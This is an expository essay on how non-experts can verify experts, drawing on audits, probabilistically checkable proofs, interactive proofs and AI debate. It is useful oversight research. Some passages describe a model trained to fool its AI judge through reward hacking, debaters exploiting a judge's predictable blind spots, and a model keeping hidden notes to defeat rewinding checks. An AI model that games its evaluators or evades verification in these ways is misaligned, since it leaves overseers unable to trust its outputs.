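The last number is larger than the list itself, because random picks repeat some addresses. The donor might as well visit every house.

A dishonest manager chooses how many entries to falsify. She has to invent 500 entries to take credit for 500 parcels that never left the warehouse, and the donor will probably find one of them. But the donor will probably miss the single false entry she needs to hide the one parcel she gave to her brother. The e in the formula is therefore the smallest fraction of false items that would support the false conclusion. After 59 clean checks, the donor has good evidence that the total is roughly right, but hardly any evidence that every entry is true.

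### Audits and predictable tests

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken tested how much the prospect of an audit changes behaviour. His field experiment covered more than 600 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In some villages, chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would certainly examine their project. In the others, the chance of an audit stayed at its usual 4 per cent. Afterwards, engineers dug samples out of each road to estimate what it had really cost, and Olken compared their estimates with the officials' accounts.

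In the villages without the extra audits, around 28 per cent of the reported spending was missing. The missing share was about eight percentage points lower in villages that knew they would be audited. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

Raising the chance of a check from 4 to 100 per cent therefore removed less than a third of the apparent theft. One likely reason is that the auditors mostly reported faults of procedure, which seldom lead to punishment. The formula assumes that anyone who checks a false item will recognise it as false, but an auditor who sees a thin road and tidy receipts may not detect the theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the audits did little to discourage.

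Scientists audit their own literature in a similar way. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. A statistically significant result was reported in 97 per cent of the original studies but found in only 36 per cent of the repetitions. At that rate, a few repetitions would have revealed a problem, because three studies chosen at random would all have succeeded only about one time in twenty. But a failed repetition doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the second study can go wrong too. And someone who wants to rely on a study that nobody has repeated learns only how far to trust a typical study.

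All these calculations assume that the expert can't tell in advance what the novice will check. If the charity's manager knew which 59 addresses the donor would visit, she could deliver parcels only to those and invent the other deliveries.

Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. American regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The company's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully applied the pollution controls only then. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this, even though the instruments were accurate. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess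 emissions by attaching portable equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

### How to make one error spread

A long proof can contain a single error, like the charity's list with one false entry. In *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, the computer scientist Madhu Sudan (2009) points out that anyone can "prove" a false statement by hiding one mistake, as in the proofs that 1 = 2. A referee who reads a few lines at random will almost certainly miss it.

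The *PCP theorem* (PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof) shows that authors can rewrite their proofs so that this no longer happens. In the new format, a proof of a false claim contains so many errors that a reader who looks at a few random places will probably see one. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) gives the exact statement. Every question in NP has a verifier who tosses only a logarithmic number of coins and reads a fixed number of symbols of the proof, however long it is, such that:

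- if the claim is true, there is a proof that he always accepts
- if the claim is false, he accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever proof he receives

If the verifier repeats the check ten times with fresh coin flips, he has less than a one in a thousand chance of accepting a false claim. Sudan reports that Johan Håstad reduced the number of bits the verifier reads to three, and that the verifier then finds an error in a false proof almost half the time.

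Polynomials make this possible, as they did in the sumcheck protocol. For any ten numbers in the field of 101 elements, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 9 has those numbers as its values at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The author writes down this polynomial's values at all 101 points instead of the ten numbers alone. If she changes one of the ten numbers, the new polynomial agrees with the old one at the nine points she left alone. Two different polynomials of degree at most 9 can't agree at more than nine points, so the other 92 entries all change. A random check of the table therefore hits an altered entry with probability 92 in 101, compared with one in ten for the original list. Engineers use the same idea in error-correcting codes, which let a receiver detect and repair damage to a message.

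A dishonest author might fill the table with numbers that don't come from any polynomial of low degree, and the verifier has to detect this without reading the whole table. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which the author also supplies, for every straight line through the table, a polynomial in one variable that should describe the entries along that line. The verifier picks a line and a point on it at random, then checks whether the line's polynomial gives the table's entry at that point. If the table is far from every polynomial of low degree, the two values will disagree often enough for him to notice.

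Their proof works with maps and networks coloured with three colours. It turns the colouring into a polynomial, and the rule that neighbours must differ into a requirement that other polynomials be zero at every point of a grid. The verifier checks both properties by looking at a fixed number of places. The proof was designed to be simple because earlier versions had become notoriously hard to teach. The instructions for the verifier and for the honest author each take up about a page.

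Irit Dinur had already found a different proof, which Sudan also describes. It starts with a network that nobody can colour without breaking at least one rule, though the best colouring may break only one in 10,000. Dinur's method turns this into a slightly larger network in which every colouring breaks at least twice that fraction of the rules. It repeats this step until the fraction reaches a fixed level, which takes no more than 14 rounds for 10,000 rules. A network that can be coloured without breaking any rules stays that way throughout, so the method doesn't put honest authors at a disadvantage.

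Sudan estimated that rewriting a proof of length n in Håstad's format might produce one whose length is n raised to the power of a million. For a proof of a thousand symbols, the new length would be a number with about three million digits. By 2009 other formats had reduced the length to n times a power of log n, but they required the checker to read more bits.

### When the answers come from human judgement

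A proof in this format needs a formula, so it has the same problem as sumcheck when part of the question is an oracle. If the oracle is a person, the proof's author can't encode that person's answers in a table of polynomial values, because the person answers only the questions she is asked.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no other method can get around this in general. For computations of t steps that consult a random oracle, no protocol can always keep the number of oracle queries the verifier makes growing more slowly than t. This holds even if the protocol has many rounds, and even if the verifier only needs protection against cheats with limited computing power.

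*How to Avoid Debate* explains that some conclusions, such as whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, depend on every answer being right, so the verifier would have to check them all.

The same paper therefore considers only robust computations. A computation is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The expert can then reach a false conclusion only by giving false answers to more than that fraction of the questions, which is when spot checks work.

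Suppose the expert has read 10,000 customer complaints and says that most of them are justified. A careful person would find only 4,000 justified, so the expert has to misreport more than a tenth of them. One of the paper's protocols would go like this:

1. The expert lists every complaint with her judgement of it, and sends the verifier a hash of the list, the kind of short fingerprint that refereed delegation uses.
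2. She proves that her conclusion follows from the judgements on the list. This involves only calculation, because the list supplies all the answers that would otherwise need a person.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, which is 20 if ε is one tenth. She reveals them, and the fingerprint shows whether she has altered any.
4. He has a person judge those 20 complaints, and rejects the conclusion if any answer differs from hers.

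The chance that all 20 checks miss is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and with 44 checks it is less than 1 per cent. The verifier doesn't need a rival expert, and the number of human judgements depends only on ε. Because the fingerprint is cryptographic, the guarantee covers only cheats with limited computing power. The paper also has protocols without this restriction, but the verifier has to do more work in them.

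*How to Avoid Debate* argues that human judgement is error-prone anyway, so a conclusion that one slip could overturn would not mean much. It suggests making tasks more robust by asking the same question in different words, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This seems reasonable for complaints, but it helps less with a bridge that one weak bar makes unsafe. Asking five engineers about each bar makes a mistake about any one bar less likely, but the bridge's safety still depends on every bar. Nobody has yet worked out which real tasks are robust enough.

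The verifier also has to know what procedure the expert was supposed to follow, even if he could never carry it out himself. Many novices don't know this. For the complaints, the procedure is to judge each one and then count. A patient has no comparable description of how his doctor should reach a diagnosis, and this kind of case is among the paper's open problems.

### Returning the expert to an earlier state

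If the expert in the last example could change her list after learning which 20 complaints the verifier had picked, she would correct only those. The fingerprint prevents this, and Guan and colleagues found another way to do so when the expert is a computer program.

The verifier saves the program's complete state just after it has finished its work. He asks about one entry, restores the saved state, and asks about another. The restored program has no record of the first question, so it answers the second as though it were the first. Its answer about each entry was therefore fixed when he saved the state, as if it had written them all down. This technique, called *rewinding*, needs no cryptography, so it works even against a program with unlimited computing power.

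Guan and colleagues tested the method on a task from the first experiments with debate. A simple classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six bright dots in a picture of it, and is right 59 per cent of the time. The verifier had to check the claim that a majority of the classifier's guesses, made from many different sets of six dots, agreed on a certain digit. It consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, and this number hardly changed as the task grew from 256 guesses to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) in the largest version.

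This follows from the formula at the start of this section. In a typical case, a liar would have had to falsify about 31 per cent of the guesses to change the majority, so the chance that 76 random checks would all miss the false ones is 0.69⁷⁶, or less than one in a trillion. That chance depends on the fraction of guesses the liar must falsify, not on how many guesses there are.

The experiment is a good test of the protocol but provides little evidence about harder tasks. Guan and colleagues chose pictures on which the majority was fairly clear, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many guesses. The protocol becomes useful when the answers feed into further steps, or when later questions depend on earlier answers. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct calculation would have, but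 the prover took about 60 times as long. The researchers also assumed that saving and restoring the program takes no resources, which would not be true for a large AI model.

The guarantee fails if the program can keep notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. A model with internet access could leave itself a list of the questions it had already answered.

### Witnesses questioned apart

In the story of Susanna, which Catholic Bibles include in the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse a married woman of meeting a lover under a tree in her garden. The assembly condemns her to death. Daniel has the elders separated and asks each what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other says an oak, and the assembly turns against the elders instead.

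Daniel didn't know what had happened in the garden, but he only needed a question that two honest witnesses would answer the same way and two liars had not thought to rehearse. If each elder had picked one of ten kinds of tree at random, they would have agreed one time in ten, and on three such details one time in a thousand. But liars don't invent details at random. They may both name the tree nearest the gate, and then their agreement is weak evidence that they are honest. Honest witnesses also misremember trees, so a judge who condemned everyone who disagreed about a detail would reject a lot of true testimony.

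Michael Ben-Or and others brought this method into complexity theory in 1988. As Sudan recounts, they imagined two provers who agree to be "separated and quizzed", so that the verifier can look for contradictions between their answers. Two such provers can convince a verifier of claims in the class NEXP, whose written proofs can be exponentially long. Unlike debaters, both provers may be lying and working together, as the elders were. Lance Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser found that adding more provers does not let the verifier check more kinds of claim.

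Questioning two provers separately and rewinding one prover both force a prover to answer without knowing what else the verifier has asked. If the prover is software, the verifier can also question separate copies of it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in 2019 on how non-experts could get correct answers from experts. In one of the resulting methods, called *cross-examination*, a debater may question a copy of her opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. In the physics debates, teammates played the role of the copy.

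Suppose Alice says early in a debate that a train is moving at constant "velocity", and later needs the word to mean speed in one argument and speed with direction in another. Bob asks a copy of Alice, who has seen only the first statement, what she meant. The copy can't know which meaning will be convenient later, so she may well choose the one that undermines the later argument.

Cross-examination doesn't help against the obfuscated arguments that made those debates fail. Alice's claims about the million intervals are definite from the start, and every copy of her will repeat them. She doesn't know where the factor is, so she isn't hiding it. Questioning the copies separately only reveals where their answers differ, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make.

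Oral examinations combine the two kinds of check. The examiner draws topics at random, and the candidate can't look at the next one before answering. A student who has learned 80 per cent of the syllabus answers all five of five random questions correctly about one time in three. Even a novice could conduct the examination with a sheet of correct answers. But candidates can tell later candidates what the questions were, so the examiner needs new questions for each.

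### A listener who can check only one thing

Sometimes a novice can make only one check. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied this case in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004). In their model, a speaker wants a listener to grant a request. The right decision depends on two facts that the speaker knows, but the listener has time to verify only one of them. The listener announces in advance how he will choose which fact to check and what result will persuade him.

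Suppose an employer wants to hire an applicant if her results in two previous jobs add up to at least 1, where each result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He can call only one former employer. If he picks which one to call and hires her if the result is at least ½, he makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If he instead lets her choose which one he calls and hires her if the result is at least ⅔, he is wrong one time in six. Glazer and Rubinstein show that no rule has a lower error rate.

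Letting the expert choose the question helps here, although this seems to contradict everything above. The employer knows she will show him her better result, so if even that is below ⅔, the other is lower still, and the two together are probably too low. A good result in one job can also make up for a bad one in the other.

The employer can't use this rule if the job requires two separate skills, because an applicant with only one would ask him to check that one. He has to choose the skill at random, and if he tosses a fair coin, she still gets through half the time. This matches the formula for a single check when half the items are false. Favouring one skill doesn't help him either. If he checks the first skill with probability p, applicants who have only the first get through with probability p, and those who have only the second get through with probability 1 − p. As long as he hires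 everyone who has both skills, these two error probabilities add up to 1.

A novice who can ask an expert only one question might therefore ask for her best evidence if one strong piece would be enough. If every part of her case has to be right, he should be the one to choose which part to ask about, and she should not be able to predict his choice.

### What human experts can do that a prover cannot

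The protocols with a single expert assume that she can't adapt her answers to the questions. But human experts remember what a novice has already asked, and by the fifth question a clever one may have guessed what he is looking for. Experts also talk to one another. Daniel could separate the elders before questioning them, but two consultants in the same town may have been talking for years before a novice questions them.

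Having the expert write down the answers before the questions are chosen solves part of this problem. If the charity gives the donor its complete list before he picks an address, the manager gains nothing by remembering every question. An accountant gets the same protection by asking for the ledger before choosing which invoices to check. A scientist who publishes the plan of a study before collecting the data gives her readers similar protection. This works only for what an expert can write down in advance, and doctors and engineers form much of their judgement only when someone asks about a particular case.

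Experts can also refuse to answer. In an interactive proof, the verifier treats silence as a failed answer and rejects. A human expert may have a good reason to refuse, such as a patient's privacy or a lack of time, so a novice who treats every refusal as a failed answer will reject many true claims.

Excusing refusals is also dangerous. Suppose the donor lets the manager withhold up to 5 per cent of the addresses because some families don't want strangers to know that they receive food parcels. If she has invented 5 per cent of the deliveries, she can withhold those addresses. All the addresses he may visit are then genuine, so he will find nothing wrong however many he checks.

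## Judges who make mistakes on single steps

The outcome of the debate about the bridge depended on the mayor reading his callipers correctly. He might misread them once, or make the same mistake with every rusty bar. Worse, Evans or Ford might know which bars he gets wrong and steer the argument towards one of them.

Random slips are the easiest mistakes to deal with. Suppose a judge checks any single step correctly 99 per cent of the time. If he checks all 100 steps of an argument, he has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of making no mistake. In a debate he checks only the last step, so a random slip misleads him 1 per cent of the time.

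He can also ask other people. If three equally careful people check each of the 100 steps separately and the majority decides, every majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. Voting helps less careful people too. Suppose each of five judges is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong if three, four or all five of them are wrong, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

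or about 0.9 per cent. (There are ten ways to pick the three who are wrong, and five ways to pick the four.) This assumes that one judge's mistakes have nothing to do with another's.

### How many checks a fallible verifier should make

A novice who questions a single expert has no rival expert to narrow the dispute to one step. He needs many checks, and he can slip in each of them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when such a review is reliable. Their expert is a language model, and their novice is a person who asks it for details and checks them. They describe each check by three numbers:

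- q, the highest chance that a false claim passes if the person does the check correctly
- c, the lowest chance that the person does it correctly
- a, the lowest chance that an honest model gives an answer good enough to pass

In the worst case, a false claim passes whenever the judge makes a mistake in the check. If the judge does the check correctly with probability c, and a correct check passes a false claim with probability q, then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). For c = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this is 0.55.

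The person starts with a score of 1. He divides it by 0.55 after each passed check, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it when the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, his score behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything on every bet, at odds that are fair at best. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most one chance in twenty of ever reaching £20, so the person accepts a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model adapts its answers to his questions.

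After five passes the score is 19.9, which is slightly too low, so he needs six. A true claim must also pass all six checks. Even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance that he does all six correctly is only 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives him another opportunity to reject a true one. The limit on false acceptances therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the limit on wrong rejections sets a maximum. Sometimes the minimum exceeds the maximum, and then no number of checks is guaranteed to meet both limits.

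Zhang and colleagues also ask when several small checks are better than one large one. In their example, a model claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, each with 20 rows and 20 columns. The person can redo the whole multiplication, which exposes any mistake if he gets it right. Or he can use a shortcut that Freivalds published in 1977. He multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which differ at least half the time if the claim is false. The goal is to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones, with the same total effort in every row:

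| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four quick checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five quick checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six quick checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only the five quick checks are certain to meet both limits. The full multiplication would catch every error if done correctly, but the person makes a mistake in it 6.2 per cent of the time and has no second chance to catch a false claim. He makes a mistake in each quick check less than 1 per cent of the time, and a false claim is accepted only if it passes all five.

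The comparison depends on these assumed rates of human error. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would meet both limits too. Small checks are better only if each is so much easier that it offsets the extra chances to make a mistake.

Random checks are as bad at catching a single flaw here as they were with the charity's list of parcels, and human mistakes make them worse. Suppose a conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and the organiser has time for 20 checks and does each one correctly nine times in ten. She would need more than 300 passed checks to accept the schedule at the 5 per cent level, and she would almost certainly make a mistake before she finished.

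Another option is to give each step to a different person. Zhang and colleagues mention experiments by Saunders and others in 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The method caught some invalid arguments, but the combined verdict was unreliable. Judgements of single steps varied widely, which suggests that even a short step can be hard to judge.

The number c is also hard to establish because it has to hold whatever the model does, including when the model gives accurate answers in a form that is difficult to check. A success rate averaged over many people and questions is not enough, because a dishonest model would look for the questions on which people do worst. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their checks on people. In their simulations, a second language model took the person's place and chose its own questions. On one set of very hard exam questions, one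 such verifier accepted 32 per cent of the false answers it was first given and only 25 per cent of the true ones.

### Mistakes that everybody shares

Rust takes up more room than the steel it replaces, so a bar with 17 millimetres of sound steel can measure 20 millimetres across. A mayor who doesn't know to scrape off the rust first will get 20 every time, and so will fifty townspeople with callipers. Their agreement adds as little evidence as the agreement of Goldman's surveyor who always repeats what Adams says.

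Mistakes can also overlap in part. Statisticians measure the overlap by a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they all err on the same questions. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of language models as judges, gives a formula for how far the share of wrong votes varies from question to question. For K judges who are each wrong with probability ε, its variance is proportional to

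ε(1 − ε) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

If ρ is 0, the variation in the share of wrong votes shrinks towards zero as the jury grows, so the share stays close to ε and a wrong majority becomes very rare. If ρ is 1, K cancels out, and a jury of any size is no better than one judge.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a model in which some questions are harder than others for the whole jury. For five judges who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the model gives these results:

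| Correlation between the judges' mistakes | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% |
| 0.7 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit of voting. Adding judges would not restore it, because at a correlation of 0.5 a jury of thousands would still be wrong nearly 8 per cent of the time. In *When the Judge Changes*, juries of copies of one language model had correlations between 0.66 and 0.97. People differ more than copies of a program do, but they share many preconceptions, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

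A rival expert can sometimes get around a shared mistake. Ford could point out that the callipers measure rust as well as steel and ask the mayor to scrape the bar and measure it again. This works because he can see the flakes come off. If he saw no difference between rust and steel, she could not win, however good her argument. According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

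Irving points out that such a bias can lead to a wrong conclusion even if debate works perfectly. He regards debate as a shortcut for a huge evaluation in which people would judge every branch of an argument. If that full evaluation would give the wrong answer, a perfect shortcut would give it too.

### Mistakes that a debater can look for

Suppose Alice defends a false claim in a debate of seven rounds. In each round she has two possible moves, and Bob has only one reply that keeps him in a winning position. Her choices alone determine which of 2⁷ = 128 possible steps the judge checks at the end.

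The judge is right about 99 per cent of steps, but certain steps deceive him every time, and Alice knows which they are. If each of the 128 steps has a 1 per cent chance of being one of these, independently of the others, the chance that she can reach at least one is

1 − 0.99¹²⁸ = 0.72

The judge rules only once. He would be right 99 times in 100 if the step were picked at random, but Alice chooses it deliberately. To bring her chance of success down to 1 per cent, he would have to be wrong about no more than one step in 12,700.

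Longer debates give her more to choose from, but Bob's position improves greatly if he has a second good reply. Suppose that in the last round he can choose between two winning replies, which lead to different final steps. If he also knows the judge's blind spots, Alice has to find a position where the judge is wrong about both steps, and the chance of that is only 1 in 10,000 for each position:

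| Rounds | Positions Alice can reach | Alice can exploit a mistake: Bob has one winning reply | Alice can exploit a mistake: Bob has two in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 32 | 28% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 128 | 72% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | over 99.9% | 9.7% |

An honest expert with two independent proofs of her claim is therefore much safer than one with a single proof, even if that proof is perfect.

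Alice's advantage depends on the judge's mistakes being predictable. If he makes mistakes at random, she cannot know which step to aim for, and her chance is only 1 per cent. But she doesn't have to understand the mistakes to exploit them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a model trained by reinforcement learning to please an AI judge learns to fool the judge into giving it high rewards, because the training reinforces any trick that works. Adding an opponent that argued against the model reduced the problem.

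A jury makes Alice's search harder, because she has to find a step that fools most of its members. Suppose five judges each have blind spots on 1 per cent of steps, independently of one another. Only about one step in 100,000 fools three or more of them, so her chance of finding a step that works among 128 falls from 72 per cent with a single judge to about 0.13 per cent with the jury. If the judges' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, her chance falls only to about 64 per cent.

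Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata wrote a 2026 paper on "judge hacking", in which debaters exploit a judge's biases. Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue that a diverse jury may reduce the risk, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The jury's vote would not correct a bias that most of the jurors share.

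Carro and colleagues also argue that a jury should be judged by how it does on the worst claims an adversary could steer it towards, and the figures above support them. The jury with correlated mistakes is right about more than 99 per cent of steps, which would look excellent in an ordinary test, yet Alice can usually beat it. Their own experiments with juries, however, test average performance, because the debaters had to argue for assigned statements and could not look for the jurors' weak points.

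### Letting the critic overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Hilton and Irving of UK AISI, proposes a rule for judges whose mistakes are in unknown places. It assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with any answers he likes.

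Suppose the mayor could take 1,000 measurements and ε is 1 per cent. Ford, as the critic, may overrule ten of them. If the mayor gets no more than ten wrong, Ford can replace exactly those with the true figures. So if Evans would win whichever ten Ford chose, Evans's claim also follows from the correct measurements, and the mayor can believe it without knowing which of his measurements are wrong.

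Ford may also overrule measurements that are right. If Evans's whole case depends on the thickness of bar 17, Ford can overrule that measurement and win, even if the bar is sound. Evans needs a case that survives any ten changes, such as eleven proofs that the bar is sound, each ending in a different measurement. More generally, Hilton and Irving state that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. They are less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited. As with robust computations, the rule protects the judge but also rejects true conclusions that depend on a few answers.

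To apply the rule, someone has to decide which questions the fraction covers. It could cover the questions that people normally meet, such as all the measurements that townspeople take in a year, and they may get 99 per cent of these right. But debaters can steer every debate towards rusty bars, which make up a tiny part of ordinary measurements and which the townspeople may nearly always measure wrongly. Similarly, in the 128-step example, the judge is right about almost every step but wrong about the one that Alice picks.

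The other option is to measure the fraction on the questions that debates end with once the debaters have learned to play well. Researchers can identify these questions by watching trained debaters, whereas they may not know which questions people normally meet. They would still have to assume that the judge is wrong about only a few of the questions that end debates. Hilton and Irving want assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but there is little evidence so far. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the cognitive and social properties of the human judgements used in training AI as "strikingly under-examined".

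Another difficulty is that Bob can't write down his choice for every possible question. Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of him, which they call Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the judge is about to answer a question, someone asks Cliff whether Bob may overrule the answer, and then rewinds him. The verifier tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure he doesn't say yes too often. The scheme keeps the choices consistent, but Cliff has to have thought about a great many questions in advance. Hilton and Irving wonder whether he could choose gradually during the debate, but they don't know how, because different branches of an argument may depend on the same questions.

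In the comments, Wei Dai objected to the rule itself. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program eventually stops, with the judge replaced by a box that always knows whether a program will stop. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all the questions the box could answer, so Bob can overrule the box on every one of them, and Alice can't win unless she can prove her answer without it. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was. It also requires Bob to choose which answers to overrule after he has seen the question. The version with Cliff allows this, because it starts with the question and freezes Bob afterwards.

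The same could happen to the mayor. If the fraction refers to measurements on every bridge in the country, 1 per cent of them is more than enough for Ford to overrule every measurement the mayor could make on this bridge. Evans would then lose, however many ways he had of proving the bar sound. The mayor could avoid the problem by measuring the fraction only on the questions that end debates about this bridge, but he would then need some reason to think he is seldom wrong about this bridge.

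Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε when there are often no known right answers to compare with people's judgements. A commenter suggested that larger teams with more expertise and time could answer some questions more accurately, which would provide an estimate. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. The commenter admitted that this second method "isn't amazing". It would measure how much overruling the work can tolerate, which may be much less than the judge's mistakes require.

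## Questions without a definite true answer

A judge can be wrong only about a question that has a right answer, and the theorems about provers and verifiers assume that every question has one. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Their model starts with a set of statements and a fixed rule that labels each one true or false. Nobody in the conversation can look up the labels, but the guarantees depend on them. Soundness applies to statements labelled false and completeness to statements labelled true, so neither covers a statement that has no label.

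A debate about such a statement still produces a winner, but the judge may learn nothing about the question from the result. The mayor concluded from Ford's victory that his bridge was unsafe, because Evans would have won if it had been safe. If "safe" had no definite meaning, Ford's victory would have shown only how this judge responds to these arguments.

Four kinds of claim cause trouble:

- vague claims, such as "This man is tall", said of someone who measures 178 centimetres
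- claims of chance, such as "There is a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow"
- value judgements, such as "The town should spend more on making its bridges safer"
- claims that the evidence doesn't yet settle, such as "A pupil of Rembrandt painted this portrait", if the workshop left no records

The claim about the portrait is either true or false, and perhaps the claim about rain is too, but no expert can show the judge whether they are true.

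The method of halving a dispute fails on vague claims. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a man of 2,000 millimetres is tall and a man of 1,600 is not, and the judge asks them to find where tallness begins. After nine rounds of halving, they reach two men whose heights differ by less than a millimetre, and the judge has to say that only one of them is tall. Measuring the men won't help him decide. Halving works when two servers disagree about a computation because their results first differ at a particular step, whereas no particular height separates short from tall.

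The judge can avoid this by choosing a definition beforehand, as the mayor did when he required every bar to carry twice its heaviest load. The debate then settles the new question, which may differ slightly from the one the judge cared about.

### Testing a single forecaster

If a forecaster says there is a 30 per cent chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one proves her wrong. A novice can still check her record with the *calibration test*. He takes all the days on which she said 30 per cent and checks that it rained on about 30 per cent of them, then does the same for every other figure she used.

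A forecaster can pass this calibration test and still be of little use. Suppose half of all days have a 90 per cent chance of rain and the other half 10 per cent, and she knows which are which. She can forecast 50 per cent every day and pass, because it rains on about half the days. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an expert can pass with forecasts less informative than her honest ones, as long as they are right on average. The test therefore won't stop her from withholding information from her client if she profits from doing so.

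A forecaster who knows nothing can also pass the calibration test. In 1998, Foster and Vohra found a way to choose forecasts partly at random that passes the test whatever the weather turns out to be (Pomatto 2019, *Testable Forecasts*).

Pomatto uses a simpler test to show how randomness helps an ignorant forecaster. The tester has a benchmark forecast, and the forecaster passes if the weather that occurs was more likely under his forecast than under the benchmark. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. If the benchmark gives each sequence a probability of 1/1,024, an ignorant forecaster can pick one at random, declare it impossible and give each of the others a probability of 1/1,023. He fails only if the sequence he picked occurs, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance whatever the weather.

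*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) considers forecasts made period by period, with finitely many possible outcomes in each period. It proves that if a forecaster who announces the true probabilities is sure, or nearly sure, to pass a given test, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows nothing about the process can produce forecasts that are as likely to pass on every possible sequence of outcomes.

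The proof treats the test as a zero-sum game between the forecaster and Nature, who chooses the weather to make him fail. If he knew Nature's probabilities, he could announce them and pass. The *minimax theorem* implies that a player who may randomise can do just as well without knowing his opponent's plan. So some random way of forecasting passes whatever Nature does. In interactive-proof terms, a test that is complete for every possible process can't be sound.

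The result depends on its conditions, and later work has found which of them matter:

- **A deadline.** Pomatto states the theorem for tests that reach a verdict after a number of observations known in advance.
- **Only actual forecasts.** According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), Shmaya extended the theorem in 2008 to all *prequential* tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts made along the way. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. To escape both theorems, such a test must do without a fixed deadline and also ask what the forecaster would have predicted after events that never happened.
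- **No prior knowledge of the process.** If the tester can rule out some processes, a test may work. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, consider processes that an observer can gradually learn to predict. Their expert has to name a date by which she will know enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An ignorant forecaster can't manipulate this test.

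Pomatto worked out exactly which restrictions on the process make a test possible. Where one is possible, the tester can compare the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts with hardly any opinion and learns from the data. The test guarantees only that, for every strategy an ignorant forecaster might use, there is at least one permitted process under which he will probably fail. He may pass under others.

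Another approach replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcomes. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) finds that such a contract can attract experts and deter charlatans if the experts can acquire more information.

### Comparing two forecasters

Adding a second forecaster changes the result. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) assumes that one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities. The novice doesn't know which one, or anything about the process that generates the outcomes. He compares the probabilities that each forecaster assigned to the outcomes that occurred. He can reach any desired precision in a fixed, finite time, using only forecasts that the two actually made.

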